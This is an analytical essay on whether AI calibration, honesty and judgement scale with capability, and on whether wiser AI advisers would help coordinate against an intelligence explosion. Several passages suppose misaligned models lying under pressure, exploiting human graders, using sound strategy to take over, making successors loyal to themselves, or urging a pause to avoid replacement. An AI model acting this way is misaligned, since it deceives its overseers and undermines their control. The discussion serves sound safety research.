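Calibration error may fall even when a model has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% regardless of model size. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy had risen towards that range.

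This kind of improvement disappears when the questions get harder. The same study calculated how much each model's confidence needed to be softened, on a scale where 1 means no change. The value for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ordinary science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular myths. Contestable questions also have plausible wrong answers, so a leading model's good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of how it will do on contestable ones.

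*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports similar results for larger models. It asked six models to judge the age of a text's author and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5 was the only one significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation was a weak 0.12. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no significant relationship, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. This is a single, unusual task, but it shows that a highly capable model's stated confidence can carry almost no information about whether its answer is right.

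Honesty scores don't reliably follow capability either. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated models for use by the Dutch government, gave GPT-5 the highest score for factuality, 0.76, and the lowest for honesty, 0.14. The older GPT-4o got 0.43 for honesty. An informal post, *Smarter models lie less*, found that more capable models tended to be more honest on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The correlations between honesty and three capability tests were 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, and the first was compatible with no relationship. However, MASK's public ranking counts dodging the question as not lying, so it may overstate the honesty of evasive models.

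A model can also do well on one measure of judgement and less well on a similar one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) scored fourteen models separately on holding back from answering when they should and on calibration when they did answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back most often but was only average in calibration. Claude 5 Sonnet held back less, had the best calibration and came first overall. A developer who trained a model only to hold back might get one that declines more questions but is still poorly calibrated on those it answers.

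Models therefore seem to learn more about misconceptions and moral norms as they scale. They also seem to gain some skill at judging arguments, since newer and larger models did better on the critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected. Calibration, candour and resistance to pressure depend much more on how a company trains its models than on scale. That helps with one side of Dai's dilemma, because if a quality doesn't rise automatically with capability, developers may be able to improve it without raising capability.

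### What a correlation across models can't show

Correlations alone don't justify that last step. Large hospitals may have both better scanners and more surgeons, but hiring a surgeon doesn't improve the scanner. Similarly, more computing power can raise both a model's TruthfulQA score and its mathematics score, even if teaching it about misconceptions would do nothing for its mathematics. A high correlation can be used to predict what will happen if a company builds a bigger model, but not what a targeted change to an existing model will do.

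A low correlation doesn't guarantee safety either. Calibration might be unrelated to capability among existing models because few companies have trained for it. If companies began to train for it, and calibrated agents wasted less time on bad ideas, better calibration would also raise capability, and no earlier comparison of models could have shown this.

The correlation between capability and safety also depends heavily on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misalignment among 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 models added later. Within individual companies, the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This suggests that developers' choices have a large effect,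 but doesn't identify which choices.

Sometimes the correlation comes from the tests themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that sharing a marking method was a better predictor of whether tests would agree than sharing a subject. Tests marked by an AI judge tended to rank models alike whatever they were meant to measure. In one well-known test of bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other tests of bias. Tests of judgement could easily have the same fault.

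To learn whether an intervention that improves judgement also raises other capabilities, researchers have to apply it to one copy of a model and compare that copy with an untreated one on both. Damani and colleagues' experiment did this on a small scale. To address Dai's question, the comparison would need to include the kind of work he is worried about, such as the open-ended research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set their agents. If the treated copy judged arguments better but did no better at AI research, the intervention would have improved judgement without adding to Dai's worry. I expect some overlap, because judging arguments and doing AI research both involve noticing when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion.

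### Would sound advisers warn against an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would face decisions in rapid succession, many hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the treatment of digital beings. Goldhaber predicts that AI advisers with reliable and shared methods of finding the truth would recognise such dangers and help humanity coordinate a response. If he is right, improving AI judgement may be worth some spillover into other capabilities.

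His argument has several premises. People must rely on AI advisers, and the advisers must reason well enough to deserve that reliance. Different advisers must share enough standards for people to trust one another's conclusions. The danger must be real, since a sound adviser would warn of it only if it were. Finally, the people who control AI development must act on the advice.

Some of Dai's readers dispute the last premise. They say that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but can't coordinate the world to stop. The warning may not even require a wise model, since a fairly ordinary one could infer that slowing down is prudent from the fact that leading experts disagree about whether anyone can control such systems.

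Whether better advice would help depends on why people fail to coordinate. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. A company that thinks its rival will pause with probability q expects 4q from pausing and 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2 from racing, so pausing is better when q is above 2/3. Both companies prefer a joint pause and only need enough confidence that the other will pause, which advisers trusted by both could provide.

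Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Racing then has an expected value of 3q + 2, which is higher than 4q however much the company trusts its rival, so reassurance is useless. Advice could still help by changing a company's estimate of the prize, for example by convincing its leaders that a lone winner would lose control of what it built. Even if many people see the danger, a leader who privately believes the prize is worth 5 hasn't accepted that argument. Goldhaber worries that models with different views could make things worse, with some groups following cautious advisers while others race ahead.

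A more serious objection is that sound judgement improves any plan, including a misaligned model's. Dai accepts that if models of roughly human ability don't share people's goals, better strategy would help them take over. One critic adds that a somewhat misaligned system might be clever enough to make its successors loyal to itself, which would be far worse than if it were too confused to do so.

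Misalignment would also make the warning less informative. A model that doesn't want a successor to replace it might recommend a pause whether or not further development is dangerous, so its warning wouldn't be evidence of danger. It could still make the same strong arguments as an honest adviser. People would need evidence about the model's goals as well as its reasoning, and the tests of calibration and argument don't measure goals.

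Dai recommends improving models' strategic competence mainly to people who are fairly confident that models near human level will be aligned but worried about what comes later. He means the highest-level strategy, such as deciding whether to build a technology at all, because companies will improve models' handling of concrete tasks anyway. He thinks this may be easier to train than philosophy, since the target is clearer and it builds on lower-level planning skills. Those advantages also make it more likely to spread. Goldhaber expects strategic competence to follow general capability and thinks shared, trusted standards need deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. That work would add little to what models can do, so it is the part of Goldhaber's plan that Dai's dilemma affects least.

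### Act now, or wait for cheaper tools?

One reason to wait is that AI systems may soon build most of the tools for reasoning. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden argued in a Forethought article in April 2026 that automated research will let anyone with enough computing power build strong tools quickly. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools, and making sure that the tools give accurate answers where nobody can easily check them.

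Automation won't speed up some of the work much, however. Suppose a tool needs twelve months of engineering and twelve months of collecting expert judgements. If automation makes the engineering ten times faster, that part takes just over a month, but the experts still need a year. Collecting the judgements now would leave only the month or so of engineering. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest gathering examples of wise decisions and recording researchers' internal discussions. They also suggest designing ways for models to train against themselves that have a good chance of leading to the truth, in case models can benefit from such methods before they can invent them.

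The two risks that worry them most are both reasons to start early. The first, which they call epistemic misalignment, is that a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Conceptual research is most at risk, because people are poor at telling a clarifying idea from a merely satisfying one. The second is trust lock-in, in which people adopt a mediocre or slanted tool early and stay with it partly because it recommends itself. They doubt that building tools earlier makes lock-in more likely, since some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. They want independent groups to be able to audit how tools work. They also suggest that organisations with good incentives but little money focus on publishing evaluations, which may cost less than building rival tools.

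Dai worries that this work could come too late. He also argued that the article's approach would leave a risk of catastrophic philosophical error, and that leaders of AI companies might read the article and conclude that they had the problem under control. The reply was that the proposals aim to improve the odds, not to guarantee success, and that slower AI development would probably help too. Both positions are reasonable, but they support different priorities. If a few more years would greatly reduce the risk, a pause is worth more than any tool. A tool that makes people overconfident could also do harm.

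Progress might be fast once it begins. Bentham's Bulldog notes that philosophy mostly needs no physical experiments, so AI systems won't have to wait for laboratory results. Dai has made a similar point about strategy. But experiments slow science down partly by exposing its mistakes, and a field without them can move quickly in the wrong direction. Dai suspects that models will find it easier to exploit human graders than to make real progress in either field.

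### Better models or better tools for people?

People who want to avoid raising AI's other capabilities can work on improving human judgement instead. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* describes tools for exploring the future, agreeing on what is true, advising decision-makers, negotiating trusted agreements and overseeing institutions. It argues that many of these tools can run on today's AI.

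Such tools should carry less risk than a model with better judgement of its own. A program that traces a claim about COVID-19 to its original hospital records is of little use to a system planning a takeover. The person using it still decides what to do, which limits how fast any benefit can spread to AI research. Tools for negotiation also address the coordination problem directly. In the example of the two companies, a reliable way to verify that a rival has paused raises q, which a wiser model on one side may not do.

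The separation between judgement and other capabilities is still imperfect. AI researchers can use a good research tool as easily as anyone else, and a tool that picks out the most important consideration relies on its underlying model's judgement. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also mention the risk that people who depend on AI tools gradually lose the ability to reason critically, which would leave them less able to notice when a tool is wrong.

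The other limitation is speed. A minister who has a month to make one difficult decision can work through a map of the evidence. During an intelligence explosion, there might be many such decisions in a month, and the minister would have to delegate some of them to AI systems. The quality of those decisions would again depend on the models' own judgement.
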